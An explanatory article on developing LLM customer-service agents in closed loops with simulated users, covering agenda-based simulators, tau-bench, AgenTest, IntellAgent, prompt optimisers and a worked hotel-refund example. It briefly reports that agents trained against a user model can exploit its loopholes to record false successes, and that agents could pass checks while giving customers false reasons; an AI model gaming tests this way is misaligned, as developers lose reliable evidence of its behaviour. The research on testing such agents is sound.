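# Building LLM agents in a closed loop with a simulated user that sets the requirements and runs the tests

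## What is a closed development loop with a simulated user, and where did the idea come from?

An LLM agent is a program that combines a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text in response to text, with tools that let it take actions such as looking up a record, changing a booking or paying out a refund. Customer service is a common use. While building an agent, a developer needs to see how it responds to users, but it doesn't have any users yet.

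In a closed development loop with a simulated user, the developer describes a task, and a second program plays the customer in conversations with the agent. A test checks whether each conversation ended well. After a failure, the developer or another model changes the agent and runs the conversations again. Real customers don't need to take part until the agent has passed. Engineers call a loop closed when its output feeds back into its input, and here the test results determine the next version of the agent.

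### The parts of the loop

The loop starts with a task description, usually in prose, of what the agent is for. A person or a model turns it into requirements, which are statements specific enough to test. Requirements that constrain the agent's behavior, such as a condition on refunds, are its rules. The agent under test is the LLM system the developer is building. It converses with a user simulator, now usually another LLM, which plays a user with a given goal. An acceptance check determines whether the finished conversation passed.

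In the last part of the loop, the developer revises the agent, often by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this differs from ordinary test-driven programming, where the programmer responds to a failing test by changing the code. The developer can also train the agent, which changes the network itself.

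Suppose a hotel wants an agent that handles cancellations under one rule: guests get a full refund only if they cancel within 24 hours of booking. To test the agent, the developer writes scenarios. Each scenario is a single test case that specifies the user's goal, what the user knows, the starting state of the world and a criterion for success. Here is one for the hotel.

| Part of the scenario | Content |
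|---|---|
| User's goal | Cancel the booking and get all 360 euros back. If that is impossible, keep the booking. |
| What the user knows | Her name is Marta Klein and her booking number is 4471. She booked "yesterday" and has forgotten the hour. |
| Starting state | Booking 4471 is active and paid. Marta made it at 10:00 on 2 June. It is now 16:00 on 3 June. |
| Criterion of success | At the end, booking 4471 is still active and the hotel has refunded nothing. |

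The simulator, playing Marta, writes that she would like to cancel and have her money back. The agent asks for the booking number, and she gives it. The agent then asks when she booked, and she says it was yesterday, so it should be fine. The agent takes her word for it, cancels the booking, refunds 360 euros and wishes her a pleasant day. The conversation is friendly, but it fails the acceptance check, a few lines of code that read the hotel's database after the last message. The database shows that the booking was cancelled and refunded thirty hours after it was made.

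To revise the agent, someone reads the transcript and adds a sentence to the system prompt telling it to look up the time of booking before offering any refund. On the next run, the agent checks the booking time, tells Marta that the 24 hours have passed, and asks whether she wants to cancel anyway. She decides to keep the room. The database has not changed, so the scenario passes.

An agent that refused every guest would also pass this scenario, so the developer needs at least one more, in which a guest booked three hours ago and must get the money back. An agent that gave Marta a false reason, or none, would leave the database in the same state as one that explained the rule properly. To catch this, developers use an LLM as a judge. It reads the finished conversation and scores it against written criteria, such as whether the agent told the guest why a full refund was unavailable.

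### Three jobs, and who does them

The simulated evaluator is everything on the other side of the loop from the agent. It writes the requirements and scenarios, plays the user, and scores the result. A person, ordinary code or an LLM can do each of these jobs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles for an LLM simulator, generating the user's turns and evaluating the agent. Writing the requirements is a third role, because LLMs now do that too.

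In the most familiar combination, an LLM plays only the user. τ-bench, a widely used 2024 test of customer-service agents, works this way. Each task has a database, rules for the agent, and a prose instruction describing a customer's goal. An LLM plays the airline passenger or shopper, and code compares the final database with the expected one. The hotel scenario above follows this pattern. According to Zhou and colleagues, many interactive benchmarks rely only on coded checks of this kind. Others use an LLM judge, which can detect finer differences in quality but has its own biases and makes mistakes.

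A second common combination automates the scenarios as well. The task-making pipeline in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) generates scenarios around existing records in a working database, has a simulator reveal its intentions gradually, and uses code to check the end state. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) includes the prompts for this kind of division of labour. One tells a model to act as an expert designer of benchmark tasks, and another tells it to turn the finished task into a user's messages.

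A development loop can also run without an LLM that plays the user or judges the outcome. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), one LLM writes tests from a specification and a second rewrites the agent's prompt until the tests pass. The conversations follow scripts, and code checks which tools the agent called and in what order. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, models specify the scenario, play both user and assistant, and evaluate the conversation, with some help from executable checks. The process is nearly the same as in agent development, but after a failure the loop revises the instructions for the scenario and leaves the assistant unchanged, because its product is a set of realistic tasks.

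Keeping the jobs separate makes it easier to find the source of a bad result. If whoever wrote the hotel's requirements took "within 24 hours" to mean "by the end of the next day", the wrong refund would pass the test even if Marta were perfectly lifelike and the checking code had no errors.

### Learning to talk by trial and error

The loop is older than LLMs and comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, which let people book a flight or find a restaurant by talking to a computer. The central component of such a system is the dialogue manager, which chooses what to do next. After asking for the destination, it might check the answer separately ("To New York, is that correct?") or include the check in the next question ("And when do you want to go to New York?"). The second way saves a turn but works less well when the system has misheard.

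According to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006), experts at the time wrote a small number of dialogue strategies by hand and tested each on real users. They usually needed many users to get statistically meaningful results, so each round of refinement was slow and expensive. When users were dissatisfied, it was often hard to tell why.

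Reinforcement learning promised a way to train a dialogue manager without showing it the right answers. The learner makes choices by trial and error, receives a numerical reward for how well things went, and shifts towards the choices that have earned more. This takes an enormous amount of practice with a partner that reacts. Recordings of old conversations cannot serve as that partner, because they contain no replies to questions that nobody asked, and the best strategy may not appear in them. Researchers therefore trained a statistical model of the user on the recordings they had and let the dialogue manager practise against that model.

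The first user simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, as Li, Lipton and colleagues recount in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016). Such a simulator has no memory of the earlier conversation and no goal, so its answers can each be plausible but make no sense together.

### The agenda

In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user both. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when one is unsure of the true situation, as a machine is when it may have misheard.) They split the state of the user, S, in two:

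S = (A, G), with G = (C, R)

The goal G consists of constraints C, such as a bar that serves beer in the centre of town, and requests R, the facts the user wants to learn, such as name, address and phone number. The agenda A is a stack of the things the user still has to say. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an "inform" item and each request into a "request" item, and puts "bye" at the bottom. To speak, the simulated user takes the top n items off the stack. The larger n is, the more information the user volunteers at once.

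The system's replies change the stack. In the paper's example, the user asks for a bar serving beer, and the system mishears, offers a wine bar, and asks about price. The program puts "cheap" on the agenda, then places a correction about the beer above it. So the user first says "No, beer please!" and answers the price question a turn later, after the system has checked that it now has the drink right. The stack gives the simulated user a rudimentary memory and a way to put urgent items first. Marta Klein's agenda would begin with her request to cancel, followed by her booking number, a question about the refund, and goodbye.

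The designers could set the few probabilities in this model by hand, without any recordings. This mattered because a team building a new system had no conversations to learn from until people could talk to it. Schatzmann and colleagues estimated that a typical collection held around a thousand recorded dialogues, while training needed around ten thousand. They set the reward at 20 points for a successful dialogue minus one point for each turn, and ran 60,000 simulated dialogues, with the system behaving randomly at first. Performance levelled off after about 25,000 dialogues at roughly 14 points, the reward for a success in six turns.

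Forty subjects, both native and non-native speakers, then held 160 dialogues with the trained system, looking for places in a fictitious town. In 145 of them (90.6%), the system recommended a venue that met every constraint, even though the speech recogniser got about three words in ten wrong. This is a good result for a dialogue manager that had learned from a hand-set simulator. It is also important for the field, because earlier work with hand-set user models had never tested the learned strategies on real users. However, the subjects were volunteers with assigned tasks, each of which had a solution, and the paper gives no figure for a rival system on the same tasks.

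Li and colleagues later published an agenda-based simulator for booking cinema tickets. The agent succeeds if it answers all the user's questions and books tickets that meet the user's constraints within the permitted number of turns. If no such tickets exist and the agent correctly says so, the check still records a failure. Li and colleagues knew that this could arguably count as a success, but they kept the rule because it hardly affected comparisons between learning algorithms. The rule would be a serious problem for the hotel agent, because the right answer to Marta is a refusal and training on that check would teach the agent that refusing always fails. They also warned that an agent trained against a user model learned from data can learn to exploit the model's errors and loopholes, so that some of its recorded successes are false.

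### Machines Talking To Machines

*Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes Machines Talking To Machines, a method for producing training conversations built around a simulated user. The usual alternative was the "Wizard of Oz" procedure, in which pairs of paid crowd workers converse to complete a task and others label every sentence by hand. That procedure was expensive, could miss situations the developer cared about, and produced some conversations that were useless for training.

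In the new method, the developer supplies only a task schema and an API client. The schema lists the details relevant to the task, which correspond to the columns of a database. For a cinema, these are the film, date, time and number of tickets. The API client is code the framework uses to query that database. From the schema and client, the framework generates a scenario with a user profile and one or more goals. The profile determines, for example, whether the user mentions everything at once and how readily they accept a substitute. A goal can make a value required or preferred, or leave it open. The framework deliberately includes some values that aren't in the database, so some simulated users ask for options that are unavailable.

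A user bot and a system bot then talk to each other. The user bot is an agenda-based simulator of the 2007 type, with the profile added. The system bot follows a fixed chart of stages: gather preferences, query the database, make an offer, allow changes, and complete the purchase. The bots exchange labelled moves, which the framework turns into template sentences such as "Book movie with name is Inside Out and date is tomorrow". The result is an outline of a dialogue that is logically correct but doesn't sound like anything a person would say.

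Crowd workers see the whole outline and rewrite it. The template above, which goes on to ask for two tickets, became "I want to buy 2 tickets for Inside Out for tomorrow." Two other workers compare each rewritten sentence with its template, and the framework drops the sentence if either finds a difference in meaning. Because the outline is already labelled, few sentences need labelling by hand. Finally, the developer trains a neural dialogue model to imitate the finished examples. The whole process can take less than eight hours.

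Shah and colleagues released 3,000 dialogues about films and restaurants. These had nearly three times as many distinct pairs of successive moves per turn as an established collection of restaurant dialogues (0.26 against 0.10), and crowd workers rated the user's lines about 4.7 out of 5 for naturalness. Both figures describe the dialogues rather than how well an agent trained on them performs with customers, although the paper says that such an agent can go live with "a guaranteed minimum task completion rate".

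They themselves addressed the objection that a simulator produces only the behaviour somebody engineered into it, whereas people talking freely might do things no developer had foreseen. They replied that a consumer chatbot needs reliable coverage of the critical cases more than it needs surprises. They also argued that any hand-drawn flow chart already contains a model of the user, which a simulator at least makes explicit. The second argument is stronger, because a developer can inspect a list of simulated behaviours and see what is missing. The first assumes that the developer knows which cases are critical.

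The method as first described runs once, from schema to trained model, and the model isn't retrained when it fails a test. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) closed the loop in a follow-up, *Bootstrapping a Neural Conversational Agent with Dialogue Self-Play*, by adding two phases of reinforcement learning. In the first, the agent trains against the simulator and receives a reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for each turn. In the second, it learns from feedback scores given by people who have used the system. They wanted the second phase because a deployed agent will meet situations that neither bot produced.

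### What language models changed

Machines Talking To Machines required a task that fits into slots. The hotel's booking number, arrival date and price fit well enough, but the 24-hour rule is a condition on what the agent may do, so a developer in 2018 would have had to program it into the system bot. With LLMs, a prose description has replaced the schema. An LLM agent can take the rule as a sentence in its prompt, and another LLM can read the same sentence and propose guests to test it with.

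Prompts have also replaced hand-built simulators. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) sorts user simulators into three generations: programs that follow rules or an agenda, neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and LLMs that act out a persona. The prompt for an LLM simulator takes minutes to write. *LOGIGEN* (2026) prints one adapted from τ-bench, and much of it does in plain English what the agenda did with a stack. The prompt supplies a profile and a task, then adds "Do not give away all the instruction at once". It also instructs the LLM not to invent an order number that the instruction does not contain, and to give a fixed stop signal once the goal is met, which serves the same purpose as the "bye" at the bottom of the agenda's stack.

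The older simulator could choose only from a short list of moves that its program derived from the goal, so the code guaranteed that it would hold back information and stick to the facts. The LLM is instructed to do these things and usually will, but the code no longer guarantees it. Balog and Zhai (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*. Rule-based simulators are easy to interpret and adjust, but they are rigid and struggle with complex behaviour. LLMs can handle open-ended conversation without task-specific training, but they sometimes make up behaviour and are hard to hold to human limits of memory and reasoning. Their knowledge also exceeds most people's, so they may become what Balog and Zhai call "superusers".

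### The case for simulating users

Balog and Zhai nevertheless make a strong case for the practice, starting with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Studies with recruited users are realistic but expensive and slow, and a small company or a university may be unable to find enough suitable people. The 2007 experiment, for example, used 60,000 dialogues with the simulator and only 160 with humans.

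Repeatability matters as much as cost. People tire and learn from one session to the next, so a second version of an agent never meets quite the same users as the first. A developer can have the simulated guest Marta Klein arrive thirty hours after booking as many times as needed. A frozen test keeps the scenarios and checks fixed while the developer compares versions of the agent. This makes it much easier to trace a change in the score to a change in the agent, even if an LLM playing Marta words her messages a little differently each time. The developer can also change one trait and keep the rest fixed, for example by making Marta more and more patient, which nobody can do with a real guest.

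Testing with simulated users also spares real people from bad versions. Companies often compare two versions of a product through A/B testing, in which each version goes to a share of their live users. This yields reliable measurements, but if the new version is poor, real people have to put up with it. When an agent gives a simulated guest the wrong refund, the hotel loses no money. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) still give similar reasons for using simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a study of agents that build web apps and documents, because recruiting users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat. They add that researchers now use simulators to train agents as well as to evaluate them.

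Balog and Zhai answer the objection that simulated users are not real users by arguing that a simulation "does not need to be perfect in order to be useful". They point to search engines, which researchers have long compared using collections of queries where human assessors have marked only some of the relevant documents. The ranking of the engines tends to change little when more documents are marked. This is a fair defence of using a simulator to decide which of two agents is better, but a weaker defence of using one to estimate how many of a hotel's guests will get the wrong refund, because a ranking can be right even when every score in it is too high.

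## How does a loop turn a task description into a tested agent today?

In a current loop, LLMs do most of the work between the developer's description and the tested agent. Systems divide that work differently, but one full cycle runs roughly like this:

1. An LLM reads the task description, usually along with the agent's system prompt and the definitions of its tools, and lists the rules the agent must follow.
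2. The program chooses which rules to test, singly or in combination.
3. For each choice, an LLM writes a scenario, and code puts the records that the scenario needs into a test database.
4. The user simulator and the agent converse. The agent's tools act on the test database or return invented results, so nothing reaches a real customer.
5. Acceptance checks score the finished conversation, using code, a judge or both.
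6. An LLM or a person reads the failed conversations and works out what went wrong.
7. The developer or an LLM changes the agent's prompt, its tools or its weights, the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts.
8. The new version faces the same scenarios from step 4 onwards. The cycle stops when every scenario passes, when scores level off, or when the budget for test conversations runs out.

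Published systems rarely cover the whole list. Some write the tests but leave the developer to repair the agent, while others use existing tests to repair it.

### The format of a test

Many current scenarios follow the format that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The agent gets tools to read and change the database of an online shop or an airline, and it never sees the simulated user's instruction.

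In one shop task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The shop's rules don't allow a return and an exchange on the same order. The agent has to find the order, compare prices, tell Mei both amounts, get her consent and record the return, which saves her more. Afterwards, code checks that the database matches a copy in which only that return was recorded, and that the agent's messages include both amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

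Comparing the database with a single expected state works only if the task has a single correct outcome. If Mei had no preference, a return and an exchange would both be acceptable, and the check would wrongly fail one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and reworded the instructions until only one outcome remained.

A database check misses skipped confirmations as well as false explanations to customers. The shop's rules require the agent to get an explicit yes before it records a return, but the final database is the same whether or not the agent does so. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing agents against business rules, found that about 60% of the conversations in which an agent broke a rule left no sign of it in the final database.

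A single pass can also be luck, because an LLM's replies vary from run to run. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task k times out of k, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each time has only a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row.

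*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the benchmark with a telecom company whose simulated customers have tools of their own, such as the settings on their phones. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice conversations and searches through large collections of company documents, and corrected some of the existing tasks.

### Who sees what

The user simulator, the agent and the acceptance check each need different information. The breakdown below shows what each needs in the case of Marta Klein, the hotel guest who booked thirty hours ago and wants her money back.

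| Information | User simulator | Agent | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta would rather keep the room than cancel without a refund | Yes | Only by asking her | Built into the expected result |
| Full refunds end 24 hours after booking | No | Yes, in its prompt | Built into the expected result |
| Marta booked at 10:00 on 2 June | No, only "yesterday" | Only by looking it up | Yes |
| The booking should stay active, with no refund | No | No | Yes |

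The agent must not see Marta's instruction, because finding out what she wants is a large part of its job. It must not see the expected result either, because it could simply produce it. The simulator has to lack some information too. If it had the exact booking time, Marta would mention it, and the test wouldn't reveal the agent's failure to look it up.

A simulated user that has the expected result can reveal the test to the agent. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025), a program that generates tests for customer-service agents, gives its simulated user a description of how the agent should behave at each step, so that the simulated user can decide when to stop. When Quan and colleagues ran IntellAgent, the simulated user sometimes included its reasoning in its messages, which revealed the purpose of the test to the agent. They excluded those conversations from their comparison.

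*CARE* (2026), which describes a loop for agents in production, separates what the user and the agent see. Given the same business state x, the user sees O_u(x) and the agent sees O_c(x). τ²-Bench also separates what they can do. The agent can't change the customer's phone settings, so it has to ask the customer to do it and rely on what the customer reports. Quan and colleagues fix the criteria for the check before the conversation starts, so that the outcome can't influence them.

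### From rules to scenarios

AgenTest shows in detail how a program can turn prose into scenarios. It takes rules from the agent's system prompt, the agent's tool definitions, and an LLM's general knowledge of the business. General knowledge supplies unwritten rules, such as one that bars a passenger from changing a stranger's reservation. For the three agents in τ²-Bench, AgenTest produced 551 testable rules. Human annotators judged 88% of all the rules correct, and 81% of those from general knowledge.

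One rule can require several scenarios. The airline allows a cancellation if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours (C₁), if the airline cancelled the flight (C₂), if the passenger is flying business class (C₃), or if the passenger has insurance that covers the reason (C₄). The agent may cancel when

C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ ∨ C₄

holds, where ∨ means "or". It must refuse when

¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

holds, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". AgenTest writes one scenario for each condition that permits a cancellation. For a refusal, all four conditions must fail together. A passenger who booked three days ago but is flying business class may still cancel, so a test that expected a refusal would be wrong. AgenTest therefore writes two scenarios for refusal: one passenger has no insurance, and the other has insurance that excludes the reason.

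Each scenario has the form "Given, When, Then". For example, given that the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, when she asks to cancel, then the agent may cancel the booking. An LLM translates the "Given" part into conditions on database fields. Code then looks for a record that meets those conditions, or alters a record to meet them if none does. Before the conversation, the code replays a correct series of tool calls to check that an agent could pass the test without breaking a rule.

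Other systems take shortcuts. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prints a single prompt that asks an LLM for the user's goal, the starting state, hidden facts about the user, the expected tool calls and the criteria for success. In *Agent Seer* (2026), an LLM reads each tool's specification and invents what the tool returns, with no live database behind the tools. This is easier to set up, but the LLM must keep the results consistent, for example by making sure that a cancelled booking stays cancelled.

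The simulated users' behavior strongly affected what AgenTest found. In the first round, they stated their requests and answered questions plainly, and the agents broke six rules in 504 conversations. Two further rounds used less convenient users. Some supplied a value the agent should have looked up, as Marta does with "yesterday". Others missed a condition by a narrow margin, or agreed to a change before the agent had listed the details. Over all 1,512 conversations, the agents broke 89 rules. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of conversations, but the share of conversations with a violation also rose, from 1.2% in the first round to 7.7% across all three.

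AgenTest tests one rule at a time, which makes failures easy to trace but misses some faults that appear when a customer wants several things at once. On the same agents, three other methods together found 26 violations, and AgenTest missed 20 of them, mostly in long tasks with several goals. Testing every combination of rules quickly becomes impractical, because n rules have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten rules. *EDGEGEN* (2026) nevertheless enumerates combinations for the simulated user to challenge, and checks against a database whether each resulting request is feasible. IntellAgent tests a sample of the combinations.

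### IntellAgent's graph of rules

IntellAgent starts from the database layout and either the agent's prompt or a document of company rules. An LLM extracts the rules, rates the difficulty of each, and estimates on a scale of 1 to 10 how likely each pair of rules is to come up in the same conversation. The rules form a graph, with each estimate as the weight of the line between two rules.

To compose a scenario, the program draws a target difficulty at random from a set range and picks a starting rule, with all rules equally likely. From there it walks through the graph, moving from rule g to rule h with probability

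P(h | g) = E(g, h) / Σ E(g, h′)

where E is the weight of a line and the sum runs over all the rules that g connects to. It subtracts the difficulty of each new rule from the target and stops when nothing is left. Suppose the hotel's refund rule had a line of weight 9 to "get a clear yes before cancelling" and one of weight 3 to "discuss a booking only with the guest who made it". The walk would go to the confirmation rule three times out of four. In Levi and Kadar's trials, always following the heaviest line produced a tight cluster of similar rules, while ignoring the weights produced combinations of unrelated ones.

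One of their published scenarios combines two of an online shop's rules: the agent must verify customers before changing their address, and it must refuse requests about other customers. An LLM first wrote the story with placeholders for the people, the order and the addresses, and the program then created matching database records. In the finished scenario, Emma Jones asks to change her address, asks in passing about her spouse's recent order, says she is entitled to the information, and returns to the address. The conversation is plausible and tests whether an agent that has verified Emma will wrongly share details from her spouse's account. However, the text still has the placeholder "A2" instead of Emma's new address, so the simulator has to invent one.

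The simulated user ends the conversation when it concludes that the agent has finished the task or broken a rule. In the critique step, another LLM call checks that conclusion against the dialogue and the agent's prompt. If the conclusion was wrong, the conversation resumes. Otherwise, the critique lists the rules the conversation tested and those the agent broke, so the developer gets a breakdown by rule as well as an overall score.

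Levi and Kadar used IntellAgent to generate 1,000 scenarios for each of τ-bench's two businesses and ran six models from 2024 on them. The models' success rates correlated closely with their rates on τ-bench, at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But the comparison covers only six models, and IntellAgent used τ-bench's own prompts, tools and database layouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also passed 70% of IntellAgent's airline tasks but only 46% of τ-bench's. The result supports using generated scenarios in place of handwritten ones to rank models. It doesn't show whether either set of scores matches what real customers would experience, because both come from simulated users.

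Individual verdicts were less reliable than the ranking. Quan and colleagues reviewed 200 failures that IntellAgent reported for agents built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and confirmed 93. They confirmed 161 of 195 for AgenTest. AgenTest is their own method, but two people read each transcript independently. It uses code wherever it can, and its judge has to support each verdict with quotations that the program looks up in the transcript. False alarms are harmful in a closed loop because the next step is to change the agent in response to them.

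### Looking for weak points

IntellAgent derives its tests from the rules. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) presents a program that also looks at how the developer built the agent. The program scans the source code for likely points of failure, such as a missing fallback, interviews the developer one question at a time, and searches the web for papers, datasets and bug reports about similar systems. An LLM then drafts a list of suspected weaknesses, which the developer can correct.

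The program tests each weakness in a separate series of conversations, starting at difficulty 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. A judge scores each conversation on the same scale. A score of s at difficulty d suggests a new difficulty of

q = d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5) / 2) − 1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program keeps q between 1 and 10. A score of 8 on the first test raises the difficulty to about 7.2, and a score of 5.5 leaves it unchanged. After several tests, the program averages their suggestions and gives most weight to scores near the middle, since very easy and hopeless tests reveal little about where the agent's limit lies.

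Komoravolu and Mrini compared the program with ten professional annotators by having both test a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles, using the same scoring scales. The program took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. Both found that the travel planner had trouble with users' constraints and the article writer had trouble with citations. Five annotators also criticised the travel planner's tone and three criticised the article writer's, but the program did not detect a problem with tone in either agent.

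Their scores only partly support their conclusion that the program finds more diverse and more severe failures than people do. The program tested the travel planner in five areas that no annotator had mentioned, but the planner scored above 8 out of 10 in four of them, so most of these were strengths. It scored 5.8 in the fifth, requests for unsafe or illegal activities. The program's best find was that the article writer scored only 3.5 for handling contradictory demands, a weakness no annotator had reported.

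The background research made the program's judgements more accurate, at least on citations. The annotators gave the article writer an average of 3.53 for its use of citations, and the full program gave it 3.60. Without the code scan and web search, the program gave it 2.24.

### Revising the agent

The right repair depends on why the agent failed. Quan and colleagues sorted the 89 rule violations by cause. In 45 cases, neither the prompt nor the tool definitions stated the rule. In 27, the agent ignored a stated rule, and in 17 it tried to follow the rule but misapplied it. Missing rules need to be added, and misapplied rules need clearer wording. When an agent ignores a rule that code can check, Quan and colleagues recommend building the rule into the tool, so that the tool blocks the forbidden call no matter how persuasive the customer is.

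Prompts are the easiest part to revise automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that edits prompts in response to transcripts. It needs a starting prompt and two sets of tasks, one for finding faults and one for comparing candidate prompts. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a few tasks from the first set. It collects the transcripts, the scores and any explanation from the check, such as an error message or a list of unmet criteria. An LLM reads these with the current prompt, identifies which instructions contributed to the failures, and writes a new version. GEPA then reruns the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole comparison set. Otherwise, it discards the edit.

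To choose which prompt to edit next, GEPA records the best score so far on each comparison task and every prompt that achieved it. It removes a prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that are among the best on many tasks. A prompt that handles one awkward request better than any other can therefore remain a candidate despite a mediocre average. Always picking the prompt with the highest average can trap the search, because the remaining budget goes to refining a single idea. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the comparison set.

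In a test on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, on six tasks covering question answering, fact-checking, mathematics, following instructions and protecting private information. GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9, though GRPO did better on competition mathematics. GEPA needed fewer than 4,000 runs per task on average, while GRPO used 24,000. None of the tasks involved a simulated user, whose replies vary from run to run and make it harder to tell whether an edit has helped.

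An optimiser may not need a pool of candidate prompts. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) at UiPath, which sells business agents, gave a single LLM tools to run the system, read the results and edit the prompt. Their optimiser, ReAPO, revises one prompt over about five rounds. It studies up to 15 of the worst results each time and usually restores the previous version if the score falls. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of the six tasks from GEPA's evaluation, at a total cost of $17 against $65. The researchers repeated each test five times and found that ordinary variation between runs could change which method seemed better, so a developer who compares two prompts on one run each may keep the worse one.

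They also tried five business tasks in which agents use tools, which are closer to the hotel's situation. ReAPO won on three. In meeting scheduling, for example, it raised the score from 44.0% to 85.9%, while GEPA reached 70.0%. GEPA did better at looking up insurance claims, scoring 90.3% against ReAPO's 80.2%. In an early edit, ReAPO had changed the prompt to require a plain-text answer instead of a call to the submission tool, and all later versions kept the mistake. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, so it could have gone back to a different one. On the remaining task, routing customer-support inquiries, neither method improved on the original prompt.

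Access to transcripts mattered most on specialised tasks. In a separate test of meeting scheduling with a smaller model, ReAPO reached 71.1% when given individual results and transcripts. When given only the overall score, its edits lowered the agent's performance from 51.4% to 36.1%.

### Two rounds at the hotel

An invented example of the cycle for the hotel uses four scenarios. The first version of the agent's prompt contains little besides the 24-hour rule. An LLM uses general knowledge to add a rule that only the guest who made a booking may cancel it.

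| Scenario | Expected result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta booked 30 hours ago and wants a full refund, or else to keep the room | Booking active, no refund | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ali booked three hours ago and wants to cancel | Cancelled, full refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Jonas booked three days ago and wants to cancel even without a refund | Cancelled, no refund | Pass | Fail | Pass |
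| Petra wants to cancel a colleague's booking | Colleague's booking unchanged | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the first round, the agent accepts Marta's claim about when she booked without checking it, and it cancels the colleague's booking because Petra has the booking number. An LLM reads the two failed transcripts and adds three instructions to the prompt. The agent must look up the booking time before discussing a refund, leave the booking unchanged if 24 hours have passed, and ask whether the booking is the guest's own.

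Version 2 passes one of the two scenarios that version 1 failed, so the loop keeps the edit. Marta now keeps her room, but the agent still cancels the booking when Petra says that her colleague asked her to take care of it. Running the full set reveals a new fault. Jonas was willing to lose his money, but the agent now refuses to cancel. Both versions pass two of the four scenarios, so the average score is unchanged. GEPA would keep both, because version 2 is better for Marta and version 1 is better for Jonas.

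In the second round, the LLM starts from version 2 and reads the transcripts for Jonas and Petra. It rewrites the instruction about late cancellations to have the agent offer to cancel without a refund and wait for a clear yes. For Petra, the developer changes the cancellation tool to reject any booking that doesn't belong to the logged-in guest. Version 3 passes all four scenarios.

Version 3 might have passed by luck, so the developer needs to run each scenario several times. The database check for Petra's scenario can't show whether the agent told her when her colleague was due to arrive, so a judge has to read the transcript. The developer also needs scenarios that played no part in the revisions, since an edit can fix these four guests' problems without helping other guests. Agrawal et al. and Dumitrescu et al. report their final scores on separate tasks for this reason.

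### Ghostwriter, a commercial version

In 2026, Sierra introduced Ghostwriter, a product that automates most of this cycle. This account relies on the company's own descriptions. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, customers can explain what they want in plain English or upload written procedures, support call transcripts, audio recordings or photographs of whiteboard sketches. Ghostwriter identifies the main behaviours and edge cases and builds an agent that can work by voice, chat and email. The product page, *Ghostwriter*, adds that the product generates and runs simulations with every build or update, diagnoses failures and proposes the next change. After release, it searches real conversations for further improvements, which gives it evidence that a purely simulated loop lacks.

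*Agents as a Service* says that a cycle of analysing, improving, testing and shipping "happens automatically", but also that Ghostwriter prepares its improvements for review. The product page specifies that the customer's team can inspect and approve what Ghostwriter has built before it goes live. Part of the team's evidence comes from tests that Ghostwriter itself generated. The page promises to "guarantee agent quality at every stage of development", but neither page reports how often agents that passed these tests later failed with customers.

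## What goes wrong when one model writes both the requirements and the tests?

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a finished product meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were the right ones. The hotel's agent passes verification if it applies the 24-hour rule as written, but it passes validation only if that rule and everything else on the list match how the hotel wants to treat its guests.

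A loop that gets all its information from one description can only verify that the agent meets the written requirements. An LLM turns the description into requirements, and the scenarios, the simulated guests' goals and the expected results all follow from those. No new fact about the hotel enters the loop after that first step, so nothing in it can show that a requirement is wrong. More test conversations don't help, because the acceptance checks compare every conversation with the same requirements.

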